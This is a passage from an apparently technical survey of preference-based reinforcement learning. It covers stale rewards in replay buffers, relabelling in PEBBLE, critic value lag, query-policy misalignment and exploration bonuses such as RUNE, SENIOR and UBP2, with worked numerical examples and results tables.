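| Two-legged walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Four-legged walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Four-legged walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
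| Cheetah run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The 0.83 figure comes from the abstract and the full results in the appendix. The main table instead lists 0.31 for REED and 0.83 for a rival method in the same row, so the two entries were probably swapped. The paper also claims that REED with 50 answers matches existing methods with 500. On the averages, this holds for the four-legged walk, where REED's 0.83 beats PEBBLE's 0.56, but REED falls somewhat short on the other two tasks.

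Lower variance is weak evidence that steadier rewards caused the better returns, because variance also counts changes that don't affect how actions compare. Suppose three successive models score one action at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, and another at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. Both scores have a variance of 0.027, yet the first action is always ahead by 0.1. Variance is also high when a reward model corrects a serious mistake, and it is zero when the model never learns anything. The distillation version came close to that extreme on the robot-arm tasks. Its network often ended up representing every state in the same way, which makes the next state very easy to predict but gives the reward model no information.

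Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether REED's rewards were better in themselves. They froze the learned reward models and trained SAC agents on them from scratch. Agents trained on REED's frozen models still did better than those trained on PEBBLE's, so the steadiness of the reward during training explains only part of REED's advantage.

In the same test, agents trained on a frozen preference-learned reward usually did slightly worse on the two-legged walk than those that had learned together with the reward. Metcalf and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward models had overfitted to the behaviour they were trained on. On the four-legged walk with more than 200 answers, agents trained on REED's frozen rewards did better than those trained jointly, and they learned faster than agents trained on the true reward. PEBBLE's frozen rewards on that task gave better, worse or equal results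 compared with joint training, depending on the number of answers. The clear gain from a fixed discriminator in the digit task therefore does not generally carry over to rewards learned from preferences. In several Atari games, frozen reward models did much worse than ones that were still being updated.

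## Stored experience that carries out-of-date rewards

Refitting the reward model also makes the rewards in an off-policy agent's replay buffer out of date, because each one comes from the model that was current when the agent acted. Unless something corrects these rewards, the critic keeps learning from them long after the model has changed.

A replay buffer can hold experience collected under many versions of the reward model. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, the buffer held a million transitions, and the reward model changed every 100,000 steps. If the buffer had stored rewards, it would have contained outputs from ten versions of the reward model when full.

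### How the critic averages old and new rewards

Critics usually train on squared error. If the buffer holds different rewards for the same action in the same state, the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average. This is easiest to see in one-step episodes, where an action's value is just its reward.

Suppose an old reward model scored action $a$ at 1.0 and action $b$ at 0.2, and its replacement scores them at 0.1 and 0.6. The buffer holds 100 samples of each action, some collected before the change and some after.

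| Action | Old score | New score | Old samples | New samples | Critic, stale rewards kept | Critic, buffer relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.0 | 0.1 | 80 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| $b$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 50 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.6 |

With stale rewards in the buffer, the critic learns $0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ for $a$ and $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.40$ for $b$. Neither value matches either model's score. The policy picks $a$, although the current model scores $b$ much higher. Relabelling recomputes the stored rewards with the current model, so the critic learns 0.1 for $a$ and 0.6 for $b$, and the policy picks $b$.

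New experience would eventually outweigh the old. If $b$'s samples stay fixed, the critic's value for $a$ after $n$ new samples is

$$\frac{80 \times 1.0 + 0.1\,n}{80 + n}$$

which falls below 0.40 only when $n$ exceeds 160. The agent already has 20 of those samples, so it must take the worse action more than 140 further times before the order flips.

The policy keeps choosing an overvalued action, which produces the data that corrects the mistake. An undervalued action is harder to correct because the policy rarely chooses it. Suppose the old model scored action $c$ at 0.1 and the new one scores it at 0.9, while both score action $d$ at 0.5. With 50 old samples of $c$ in the buffer, the critic needs more than 50 new ones before it ranks $c$ above $d$. If the agent tries $c$ in only 5% of episodes, collecting them takes about 1,000 episodes. Relabelling the old samples raises $c$ to 0.9 without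 any new attempts.

### PEBBLE

Relabelling is the central idea of PEBBLE, which runs as follows:

1. The agent explores without any task reward. It earns only a bonus, $r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$, where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state among those it has visited. A state 2 units from that neighbour earns 0.69, and a state 0.5 units away earns −0.69. Maximising the bonus spreads the agent's visits more evenly over the states it can reach, which raises the entropy of the visitation distribution.
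2. A selection routine draws pairs of segments from the agent's experience and sends them to the evaluator.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the answers so far, using the cross-entropy loss.
4. The new reward model scores every transition in the buffer, and these scores overwrite the stored rewards.
5. SAC resumes training on batches from the relabelled buffer. New transitions enter the buffer with the current model's score. After a set number of steps the algorithm returns to querying, until the budget of comparisons runs out.

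SAC trains its critic towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\big(\bar Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\big)$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is an action that the current policy picks there, and $\alpha$ sets the size of a bonus for keeping the policy random. $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, called the target network. (SAC keeps two critics and uses the lower estimate.) Relabelling replaces $r$ in this formula and leaves everything else as it was.

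Relabelling also makes the exploration data usable for learning the task. The agent collected those transitions while earning novelty bonuses, which are unrelated to the task. A critic that kept training on the bonuses would keep assigning high values to unfamiliar states, whether or not they were useful for the task. Relabelling replaces the bonuses with the reward model's scores.

Lee and colleagues also compared PEBBLE with PrefPPO on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward, and it beat PrefPPO on every task, even when PrefPPO had at least as many preference comparisons. As in the locomotion tests, the two methods differ in several ways, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of relabelling alone.

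An ablation on the four-legged walker ("Quadruped-walk") is more informative. Lee and colleagues added PEBBLE's components one at a time, gave each version of the agent 1,400 queries, and averaged ten runs. Relabelling alone improved the return significantly. Adding exploratory pre-training made learning faster and raised the final return further. They credit relabelling with making the agent robust to changes in its reward model, and pre-training with improving the reward model. The result fits the averaging example, though it comes from a single task with a single query budget.

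### Data with rewards frozen at zero

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when only part of the replay buffer goes stale. Their method labels 50,000 transitions from a random policy with the lowest possible reward, which is zero in these tasks, and pre-trains the reward model on them. The same transitions then go into the agent's replay buffer. The agent acts and trains for a while before the evaluator answers any queries, so that the first clips show something other than random movement. The usual loop then begins, and each refit of the reward model relabels the whole buffer, including the random data.

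In the ablation, Muslimani and Taylor left the rewards for the random data at zero for the entire run. They used the two-legged walker, with an evaluator that rated single segments numerically instead of comparing pairs. Performance dropped. They say this is likely because the zeros are slightly wrong, and freezing them preserves a bias that relabelling can reduce as the reward model improves. With relabelling, the method reached an average final return of 931 on this task, compared with 363 for a version of PEBBLE adapted to ratings.

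The result is notable because the frozen labels were nearly right. Muslimani and Taylor checked the true rewards of random behaviour and found them close to zero. Stale rewards in an ordinary run can be much less accurate, because they come from reward models with very little training.

Frozen zeros may do more harm when the feedback consists of comparisons, which, unlike numerical ratings, do not fix the reward model's zero point. If a refitted model scored all behaviour between −2 and −1, the critic would rate random flailing with a frozen reward of 0 above the best walking in the buffer. The ablation did not cover this case.

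In a separate test, Muslimani and Taylor put the zero-labelled data in the buffer, skipped the reward model's pre-training, and then ran PEBBLE. The average final return was 104, compared with 490 for the full method with preferences. This comparison measures the value of pre-training the reward model and is not a second test of relabelling.

Relabelling remains standard practice. The traffic-light controller in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* requests new preferences from a language model every 5,000 environment steps (about seven hours of simulated traffic) and relabels every stored transition after each reward model update. The stated purpose is to keep all rewards in the buffer consistent with a single model. Relabelling also replaces the stand-in rewards from the start of training. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) replaces the usual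 loss for fitting the reward model but still relabels the whole buffer after each update.

### Computing rewards when a transition is sampled

Ibarz and colleagues avoided stale rewards, and the need to relabel them, by not storing rewards. Their buffer stores the observation, the action, the next observation and a discount factor. Whenever the DQN agent draws a batch, the current reward model computes the rewards for that batch.

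If the reward model changes only between rounds of training, relabelling the whole buffer after each update gives the critic the same rewards as computing them at sampling time. When the model is updated continuously, as in the asynchronous 2017 loop, relabelling the buffer after every small update would be impractical, but rewards computed at sampling time are always current.

Relabelling the buffer and scoring transitions at sampling time also require different amounts of compute. Relabelling takes one forward pass of the reward model per stored transition at each refit, plus one for each new transition as it arrives. Scoring at sampling time takes one pass for every transition in every training batch, including transitions already scored in earlier batches.

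On the two-legged walker, Muslimani and Taylor refit the reward model every 20,000 steps and made one update per step with batches of 1,024. Scoring those batches as they were drawn would take $20{,}000 \times 1{,}024$, or about 20.5 million, reward-model passes between refits. Relabelling takes at most about 520,000, roughly 40 times fewer, even late in the run when the buffer holds 500,000 transitions. With the settings of Ibarz and colleagues, relabelling takes more passes than scoring batches as they are drawn. Their agent made one update every four steps with batches of 32, so scoring the batches took 800,000 passes per round of 100,000 steps, against 1.1 million for relabelling a full buffer and scoring the new transitions. An ensemble of three reward models triples all these counts, so the comparison stays the same.

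Even after stored rewards are recomputed with the new reward model, replay priorities can be out of date. The agent of Ibarz and colleagues used prioritised replay, which samples a transition more often if the critic's prediction for it was far from its target. The buffer updates this priority only when a transition is added or sampled. For example, a transition that the critic predicted almost perfectly under the old reward model might have a recorded error of 0.01, while its true error under the new model is 0.9. In their settings, the sampling rate grows with the square root of the recorded error, so the agent samples this transition about nine times less often than it should until the transition is next drawn and its priority corrected.

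### Old values in the critic

Relabelling corrects the rewards in the critic's training targets, but not the critic's own estimates of later value, which still reflect the old rewards.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose action $a$ leads to a state where the agent stays for good, earning 1.0 per step under the old reward model and 0.1 under the new one. Action $b$ leads to another such state, which earns 0.2 per step before the refit and 0.6 after it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, and ignoring SAC's bonus for randomness, the first state was worth $1.0/(1-0.99) = 100$ and should now be worth 10. The second was worth 20 and should now be worth 60. Immediately after relabelling, the critic's target for the first state is $0.1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 99.1$, which is about 89 too high even though the reward in it is correct.

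How quickly this error fades depends partly on the target network. In the SAC settings of Muslimani and Taylor, the target network moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic at every second update. Even if the critic always fits its targets perfectly, its error is only 1% smaller than the target network's, because those targets come mostly from the target network. Each move therefore removes $0.005 \times 0.01 = 0.00005$ of the target network's remaining error, and halving it takes about 13,900 moves, or 27,700 environment steps.

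The next reward model arrives after 20,000 steps, when 61% of the error remains. The critic's estimates are then about 65 for the first place and about 36 for the second, so the policy still prefers $a$. The order would reverse only after about 38,000 steps. In practice, networks generalise between states and agents rarely stay in one place, so these figures only indicate the scale of the delay.

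The delay matters most for actions whose benefits come much later. If two actions lead to the same next state, the old value of that state adds the same amount to both, so the new rewards rank them correctly at once. Relabelling therefore fully solves the problem in the one-step example, but only partly solves it when long-term consequences decide which action is better.

Resetting the critic to random weights removes the old values. If its estimates in this example restarted near zero and rose towards 10 and 60, $b$ would have the higher estimate almost from the start. But a reset also discards everything the critic had learned correctly, which can harm the policy. PEBBLE resets the critic once, when exploration ends and learning from preferences begins, and keeps only the policy. *RIME* (2024), which introduces a method for learning from unreliable evaluators, reports a significant drop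 in performance at this point. The new critic learns from a reward model trained on a few noisy answers, and its biased values then mislead the policy, erasing gains from pre-training.

*RIME* instead reduces the change in reward between phases. During exploration, it trains the reward model to predict the exploration bonus, so both the reward model and the critic are consistent with the agent's earlier behavior when the next phase begins. The agent can then keep its policy, critic and reward model. With this warm start, performance dropped less at the transition and recovered faster.

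### Relabelling with a model that is wrong

Relabelling assumes that the latest reward model is the best one for scoring old experience. This is usually reasonable, because that model has been trained on the most preference labels. But refitting the model can make some of its predictions worse, and relabelling then applies the new errors to every affected transition in the buffer at once.

Stale rewards incidentally reduce noise, because the critic averages over several reward models. Suppose five successive models each score an action with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.2. If the buffer contains equal numbers of samples from all five, the error in the critic's average has a standard deviation of $0.2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.09$. Relabelling the buffer with the newest model raises it back to 0.2. In practice, successive models share most of their training data, so their errors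 are correlated and the benefit is smaller. An ensemble is a better way to reduce noise, since its members all learn from the latest comparisons. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* trains several reward models and relabels the buffer with their average.

Neither remedy helps if the evaluator's answers are poor. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran PEBBLE on a Meta-World task in which a robot arm must press a button, with the small language model GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator. Its answers matched a scripted evaluator's only 58.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The policy performed poorly throughout training, even though PEBBLE relabelled the buffer after every refit.

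The language model had particular trouble with pairs in which both clips showed failures, such as the arm drifting upwards in one and backwards in the other. Tu and colleagues first had it judge each pair twice, with the order of the clips reversed, and discarded pairs with inconsistent answers. Accuracy rose to 64.8% and the policy improved but still failed the task. They then also had the language model write imagined trajectories that came closer to the goal, and trained the reward model to prefer these over the real ones. Accuracy on the real pairs reached 72.3% as the policy approached the best possible behaviour. Part of that rise probably came from the better policy, which produces clips that are easier to tell apart. All three versions relabelled the buffer, so the differences between them come from the feedback.

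Muslimani and Taylor found a similar limit when they replaced their random transitions with ones from a fully trained agent and also gave those a reward of zero. The method failed on the cheetah-running task. Relabelling helps little here because the reward model that supplies the new scores was also trained on the false zeros.

### Alternatives to relabelling everything

One simple option is to keep a smaller buffer. If the reward model changes every 20,000 steps and the buffer holds only the latest 20,000 transitions, it never contains rewards from more than two models. But the agent then loses much of the efficiency that motivated off-policy learning. Hybrid replay, which draws part of each batch from recent experience, keeps the older data, but the rest of the batch still needs relabelling.

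Slowing the changes gives the critic time to catch up. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* collects feedback less and less often, as the 2017 method did, partly to give the agent longer to adapt after each update. In the example above, doubling the interval from 20,000 to 40,000 steps would give the critic just enough time to put $b$ ahead before the next refit, but would also delay corrections.

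A more selective approach resets networks only when they appear to need it. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo et al., 2026) addresses reward models that overfit to early feedback, which leads to overestimated values. Its method uses the critic's outputs to decide when to reset a reward model together with the Q-function that learned from it. Resetting both addresses a weakness of relabelling, which gives a critic new rewards, possibly from an overfitted reward model, but leaves its old values in place. The full method outperformed earlier ones on locomotion and robot-arm tasks, but it also chooses queries differently, so that comparison does not show how much the resets contribute.

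A more drastic option is to train a new policy after each refit. *DAPPER* (2025), a method for teaching robots skills, trains each new policy only after its reward model has converged on the answers so far, so each policy learns from a single version of the preference reward. *DAPPER* does this mainly to give the evaluator varied behaviour to compare, and it adds a reward for behaviour that differs from that of past policies. The obvious drawback is the extra computation needed for repeated training.

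Starting over with a new policy also works only if the reward model can train a policy that did not help to shape it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by McKinney and colleagues that rewards learned online can fail at this, even when the new policy differs only in its random seed. The paper's own method learns a correction to a hand-written reward, and new policies generally trained well on the corrected rewards. In a glucose-monitoring task, however, the new policy got worse when it trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while learning the correction.

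An agent that learns directly from comparisons, without a reward model, has no predicted rewards to become out of date. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) updates its policy this way and collects new preferences throughout training. Each update uses all the comparisons collected so far, including those between clips from much older policies. Reusing comparisons is safer than reusing predicted rewards, because an evaluator's choice between two clips remains valid when the networks change, as long as the evaluator's standard stays the same.

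## Comparisons that miss what the current policy does

An evaluator's comparison of old behaviour remains valid training data for the reward model, but it may do little to improve the current policy. Once a simulated robot can walk, for example, a comparison between two ways of falling over hardly helps it walk better.

The visitation distribution $d^\pi$ of a policy $\pi$ describes how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "query-policy misalignment" for queries about segments outside the current policy's visitation distribution. The problem mainly affects off-policy agents, whose queries usually come from stored past behaviour. On-policy agents avoid it because their queries come from what they have just done.

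Many methods choose the queries that seem most informative, such as those on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most, yet they often do little better than random choice. Hu and colleagues attribute this to misalignment between queries and the current policy, since a query can improve the reward model a lot and still concern behaviour that the agent has abandoned.

### Better on average, no better for the policy

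Suppose 90% of the stored segments show a robot falling or crawling, and 10% show the slow walk it has since learned. The reward model's predictions are off by 0.3 per step on both kinds of segment. If the selection routine draws both segments of each query at random, 81% of queries compare two segments of falling or crawling, and only 1% compare two segments of walking.

If the answers cut the error on old behaviour to 0.1 but leave the error on walking at 0.3, the average error over the whole store falls from 0.3 to 0.12, and the reward model looks much better. But the current policy only walks, so the rewards it trains on are as wrong as before. If every query had compared two walks, the error on walking might have fallen to 0.1 instead. The average over the store would then be 0.28, which looks like almost no progress, but the policy would be training on much more accurate rewards.

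### From reward error to value error

The appendix to *RIME* gives a bound that makes this more precise. Let $r$ be the true reward, and let $Q^\pi_r$ and $Q^\pi_{\hat r}$ be the values of the same policy under the true and the learned reward. If the learned reward is off by at most $\delta$ on average over the policy's own visitation distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\left|Q^\pi_{\hat r}(s,a) - Q^\pi_r(s,a)\right| \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

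With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the values are off by at most 5 on average. The value error at one step is at most the reward error there plus $\gamma$ times the value error at the next step. If the average value error is $x$ at both steps, then $x \le \delta + \gamma x$, so $x \le \delta / (1 - \gamma)$.

This argument holds only if the policy stays fixed and the next state and action follow the same distribution as the current ones. The distributions match for an agent that has run for a long time, but only roughly for one that keeps restarting from the same place. The learned reward must also be on the same scale as the true one, which comparisons alone cannot guarantee.

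The bound no longer applies once the policy changes, because $\delta$ is an average over the old policy's behaviour. Suppose a robot walks 99% of the time and runs 1% of the time, and the reward model is off by 0.04 on walking and by 1.0 on running. The average error is just under 0.05, so the bound is about 5. If the policy shifts to running half the time, the average error becomes 0.52 and the bound rises to 52, although the reward model has not changed. Even before the policy changes, improving it requires comparing its usual actions with ones it rarely takes, and errors on rare actions hardly affect the average.

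Hu and colleagues prove almost the same bound and add a term for the critic. If the critic's estimates differ from $Q^\pi_{\hat r}$ by at most $\alpha$ on average, and $\epsilon$ is the average reward error, the total value error is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

With a critic error of 2, the example above gives a bound of 7 instead of 5. Both averages are again over the current policy's behaviour. Hu and colleagues present the bound as an intuitive justification and don't claim it is tight. The bound suggests spending queries on current behaviour to reduce $\epsilon$, and training the critic on the same behaviour to reduce $\alpha$.

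### A demonstration with eight answers

Hu and colleagues first show the problem in a small navigation task. An agent starts at (1, 1) on a flat square and has to reach (10, 10). It can move up to one unit along each axis per step, so the direct route takes nine steps. The true reward is minus the distance to the goal. A scripted evaluator gives eight answers about five-step segments, one per round.

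One experiment ran PEBBLE with three ways of choosing queries: at random, by ensemble disagreement, and from the policy's most recent behaviour. The first query was random in every case. After that, random choice and disagreement typically picked segments outside the region that the current policy visited. The agent learned much faster when the queries covered its recent behaviour, although the reward it learned from discouraged detours more strictly than the true reward did.

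They also checked for misalignment in larger tasks, two with the two-legged walker and one with the running "cheetah". At each round of queries, they measured how likely the current policy was to produce the selected segments. This likelihood was low for PEBBLE's usual queries. Querying recent segments instead, with no other change, raised both the likelihood and the return considerably. This is good evidence that the choice of queries matters, but a policy assigns probabilities only to actions, so the measure does not directly show whether the agent would still reach the same states.

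### Query-policy alignment

The full method, QPA, makes three changes to PEBBLE. It draws queries at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last 10. It takes half of each critic batch from those trajectories and half from the whole replay buffer, which Hu and colleagues call hybrid experience replay. It also turns each answer about two 50-step segments into 20 training examples by cutting pairs of shorter snippets from the segments and giving each pair the original answer. That answer can be wrong for a pair if a snippet leaves out the decisive moment. QPA still relabels the buffer after every refit, but needs one reward model instead of an ensemble.

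On the walker tasks, the evaluator answered 10 queries every 20,000 steps, up to 100 in total. PEBBLE drew its queries from the last 100 trajectories, which at 1,000 steps each cover 100,000 steps, or five rounds of queries. About the first half of PEBBLE's queries could therefore include behaviour from before the agent had learned anything from preferences. QPA drew its queries from the last 10 trajectories, which cover only the second half of the 20,000 steps since the previous round.

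Hybrid replay changes the critic's data just as much. With 200,000 transitions in the buffer, 10 recent trajectories make up 5% of it, so an ordinary batch of 1,024 contains about 51 recent transitions, while a hybrid batch contains about 538. QPA returns to ordinary sampling after the last preference label arrives.

The table gives final average returns for the locomotion tasks and success rates for the robot-arm tasks. Each method was run five times with a perfect scripted evaluator. SURF is a variant of PEBBLE that also trains the reward model on its own confident predictions for unlabelled pairs.

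| Task | Answers | True reward (SAC) | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walk | 100 | 949 | 389 | 611 | 803 |
| Two-legged run | 100 | 832 | 234 | 400 | 468 |
| Cheetah run | 100 | 812 | 521 | 462 | 653 |
| Four-legged walk | 1,000 | 925 | 491 | 458 | 670 |
| Four-legged run | 1,000 | 660 | 410 | 431 | 496 |
| Humanoid stand | 10,000 | 503 | 385 | 333 | 467 |
| Door unlock | 2,000 | 100% | 74% | 51% | 80% |
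| Drawer open | 3,000 | 92% | 58% | 47% | 65% |
| Door open | 3,000 | 100% | 80% | 50% | 84% |

QPA has the best average of the preference-based methods on all nine tasks, but the evidence of its advantage is much stronger for locomotion. On the robot-arm tasks, it leads PEBBLE by only 4 to 7 percentage points, and the standard deviations are mostly around 40 points.

QPA's advantage over PEBBLE on the two-legged walk also shrinks as the number of answers grows. Its return is 3.3 times PEBBLE's with 60 answers, 2.1 times with 100 and 1.5 times with 150. But alignment isn't enough when there are far too few answers for the task. On the humanoid task with 5,000 answers, QPA scored 79 and PEBBLE 28, while an agent given the true reward scored 503.

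Hu and colleagues also labelled 100 queries themselves for the cheetah task, and QPA again learned clearly better than PEBBLE.

### Which parts of the method matter

Hu and colleagues added QPA's changes to PEBBLE one at a time. They found that recent queries helped, and that combining them with hybrid replay was essential to the full gain. The snippets usually helped, but not always. Hybrid replay alone slightly improved performance in some tasks, so part of QPA's gain may come from training the critic on fresher data, regardless of what the queries are about.

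In the most direct test of alignment, Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer and left the rest of QPA unchanged. Performance declined on the locomotion tasks. They argue that old experience contains high-reward segments only by chance, so drawing queries from it wastes answers. Enlarging the query store from 10 trajectories to 50 also removed the benefit on the four-legged running task. But segments from a very small store may look so alike that comparing them reveals little. For the robot-arm tasks, they used 30 or 60 trajectories.

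Hybrid replay performed worse without extra recent data, and drawing 80% of each batch from recent trajectories worked about as well as drawing half.

When QPA received more answers, spread over all of training, it often learned faster than SAC trained on the true reward, and it ended with a higher return on the four-legged running task. Hu and colleagues suggest that comparing whole segments adds information about later consequences to the learned reward for each step. If so, a reward model can help the current policy without closely matching the true reward.

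### The case for accuracy beyond current behaviour

Labels that cover only the policy's current behaviour give no direct information about what it might do next. As in the earlier example of walking and hopping, a better gait that the reward model underrates may disappear from recent clips, and then labels on those clips cannot correct its score.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) want reward models to be accurate on states the agent has never visited. They argue that accurate rewards there would encourage the agent to try good behaviour it has not yet discovered and discourage it from trying bad behaviour. Feedback on the agent's own behaviour comes only after the agent has acted, which is too late if a robot has injured someone. They suggest asking the evaluator about hypothetical situations, either generated by a model of the environment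 or described in words, though they warn that generated videos of unfamiliar situations may be incomprehensible.

They also support feedback during training, so that the reward model adapts to the states the agent actually visits. They hold that a reward model needs both kinds of accuracy.

The tests of QPA do not show how much labels on better, still undiscovered behaviour would help. A replay buffer contains only states the agent has already visited, so drawing queries from all of it mostly adds labels on abandoned behaviour. The decline in performance shows that such labels were a poor use of a small budget in these tasks.

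Hu and colleagues draw a related distinction between exploring through the choice of queries and exploring through the policy. QPA performed worse when they removed SAC's bonus for randomness, so it also depends on exploration, but that exploration comes from the policy.

### Exploring where the reward models disagree

One way to explore is to send the agent where the reward model is least certain. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, do this with RUNE, which trains three reward models and gives the agent

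$$r^{\text{total}} = \hat r_{\text{mean}} + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

where $\hat r_{\text{mean}}$ and $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the three predictions. The models start from different random weights, so they tend to disagree about behaviour that few comparisons cover. If they predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for an action, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.33. With the initial weight $\beta_0 = 0.05$, the bonus is only 0.016. That is enough to make the agent prefer this action to one that all three models score at 0.51. Repeated at every step with $\gamma = 0.99$, the bonus would add 1.6 to the action's value.

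The weight on the bonus decays so that the agent gradually concentrates on the predicted reward. Liang and colleagues tried three decay rates, which halve the weight about every 700, 7,000 or 70,000 steps. They relabel the bonuses in the replay buffer along with the rewards, because refitting the models also changes where their predictions differ.

Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE on six robot-arm tasks, with a perfect scripted evaluator. Final success rates were equal or higher with RUNE at every number of answers tested, and many of the gains came when there were fewer answers. With 500 answers, success rose from 86% to 99% at closing a window and from 80% to 100% at closing a door. With 1,000 answers, success rose by 6 percentage points on the window and didn't change on the door, which PEBBLE alone already closed every time. RUNE also raised the on-policy PrefPPO's success at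 pressing a button from 35% to 51% with 10,000 answers.

Each figure is an average of only five runs. PEBBLE's 80% on the door task has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give, so a single run could account for the whole improvement. The consistent direction of the results across tasks is better evidence than the gap on any one task.

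On the door-opening task, RUNE also learned a reward closer to the true one than PEBBLE did, by a measure that ignores differences in reward that cannot affect the best policy. Liang and colleagues computed this distance on behaviour from a random policy, to cover a wide range of states. The result is evidence of the broader accuracy that Leike and colleagues want, but it does not show how accurate the reward was on the trained policy's own behaviour, where the value-error bound applies.

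### Exploring near states the evaluator has seen

Reward models can also disagree about places that have nothing to do with the task. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) mapped where a robot arm went while learning to turn a door lock in *SENIOR*. The arm showed no clear tendency to explore near the lock with RUNE's exploration bonus, but it was concentrating on that area by 200,000 steps with their own bonus.

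SENIOR gives a bonus for positions of the robot's hand that are common in the preference data but rare in the agent's experience. It estimates the density of each dataset at a position, divides the preference density by the experience density, and rescales the ratio to lie between 0 and 1. For example, a position with a density of 0.4 in the preference data and 0.1 in the agent's experience has a ratio of 4 before rescaling. The bonus sends the agent back to places the evaluator has already seen, so it relies on some earlier segments having been near the goal.

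SENIOR also builds its queries from pairs of replay-buffer clips in which the arm moves a lot and in clearly different directions, because people can compare such clips more easily.

Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six Meta-World tasks with a scripted evaluator, using 250 answers on four tasks and 1,000 on the other two. Adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised the average final success rate from 53% to 86%, while adding RUNE raised it to 60%. With Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), which also adjusts the reward model according to how well the critic performs, SENIOR reached 97% and RUNE 70%. Adding either half of SENIOR to MRN improved on MRN alone, so exploration accounted for only part of the gain.

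QPA averaged 53% in the same tests, no better than PEBBLE. The average hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | QPA | PEBBLE with SENIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door lock | 250 | 82% | 90% | 92% |
| Handle press | 250 | 42% | 80% | 94% |
| Window open | 250 | 20% | 36% | 68% |
| Window close | 250 | 60% | 26% | 98% |
| Door open | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Door unlock | 1,000 | 52% | 28% | 84% |

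### Planning towards uncertainty

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines exploration with planning. Its agent learns a model of how the environment responds to its actions and uses it to simulate many action sequences, each 7 or 11 steps long depending on the task. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward and final value, and adds bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the environment's response and the final value. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. Once the evaluator has given all its answers, the agent stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

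A planner can evaluate actions that the agent has never taken, so the reward model's accuracy on unvisited states matters directly. Leike and colleagues recommended combining planning with a learned reward model in 2018, partly because an agent could discover bad outcomes while planning and avoid them. During training, UBP2 instead uses bonuses to attract the agent to uncertainty. When Nabail and colleagues reversed these bonuses at test time to make the agent cautious, its success at opening a drawer fell from 78% to 31%. They suspect that the uncertainty estimates help with exploration but don't reliably measure risk.

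On ten Meta-World tasks with 500 to 10,000 answers, UBP2 averaged 76.1% success, compared with 60.8% for RUNE, 61.6% for MRN and 62.6% for the same planner without bonuses or its special choice of queries. These are averages over the whole of training, so they also reward fast learning. Removing one component at a time shows how little the reward bonus contributed:

| Version of UBP2 | Average success |
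|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| No bonus for reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
| No bonus for value uncertainty | 74.3% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about the environment | 69.8% |
| No special choice of queries | 69.3% |

Most of the gain from exploration therefore seems to come from learning how the environment works. But the bonuses overlap, and a state unfamiliar to one model is often unfamiliar to the others.

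The choice of queries mattered more, and UBP2's method conflicts with QPA's. UBP2 ranks candidate pairs from the whole replay buffer. Each reward model in the ensemble gives a probability that the first segment wins, and the pair's score is the mean of these probabilities plus their standard deviation. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 give a score of 0.99, while 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.83, so the rule can prefer a pair with a fairly clear predicted winner to one on which the models disagree strongly. It beat selection by disagreement and by entropy on difficult arm tasks, but Nabail and colleagues did not compare it with recent-only queries or with QPA.

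They also prove that the planner's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as training continues, provided the critic's accumulated error grows slowly enough. The proof assumes well-calibrated Gaussian processes, which are statistical models with explicit uncertainty, but the experiments use ensembles of neural networks. The methods without planning did better than UBP2 on the cheetah task with camera images as input.

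### Which evidence applies where

The best evidence for restricting queries to current behaviour comes from locomotion tasks with about 60 to 1,000 answers. The evidence for exploration comes almost entirely from robot-arm tasks, with 250 to 1,000 answers for SENIOR and 500 to 20,000 for RUNE and UBP2. Door unlocking is one of the few tasks on which two of the papers tested QPA. QPA beat PEBBLE by 80% to 74% with 2,000 answers in Hu and colleagues' tests, but lost by 28% to 52% with 1,000 answers in Ni and colleagues' tests. The number of answers may not explain this reversal, because the results vary widely between runs and the set-ups also differ.

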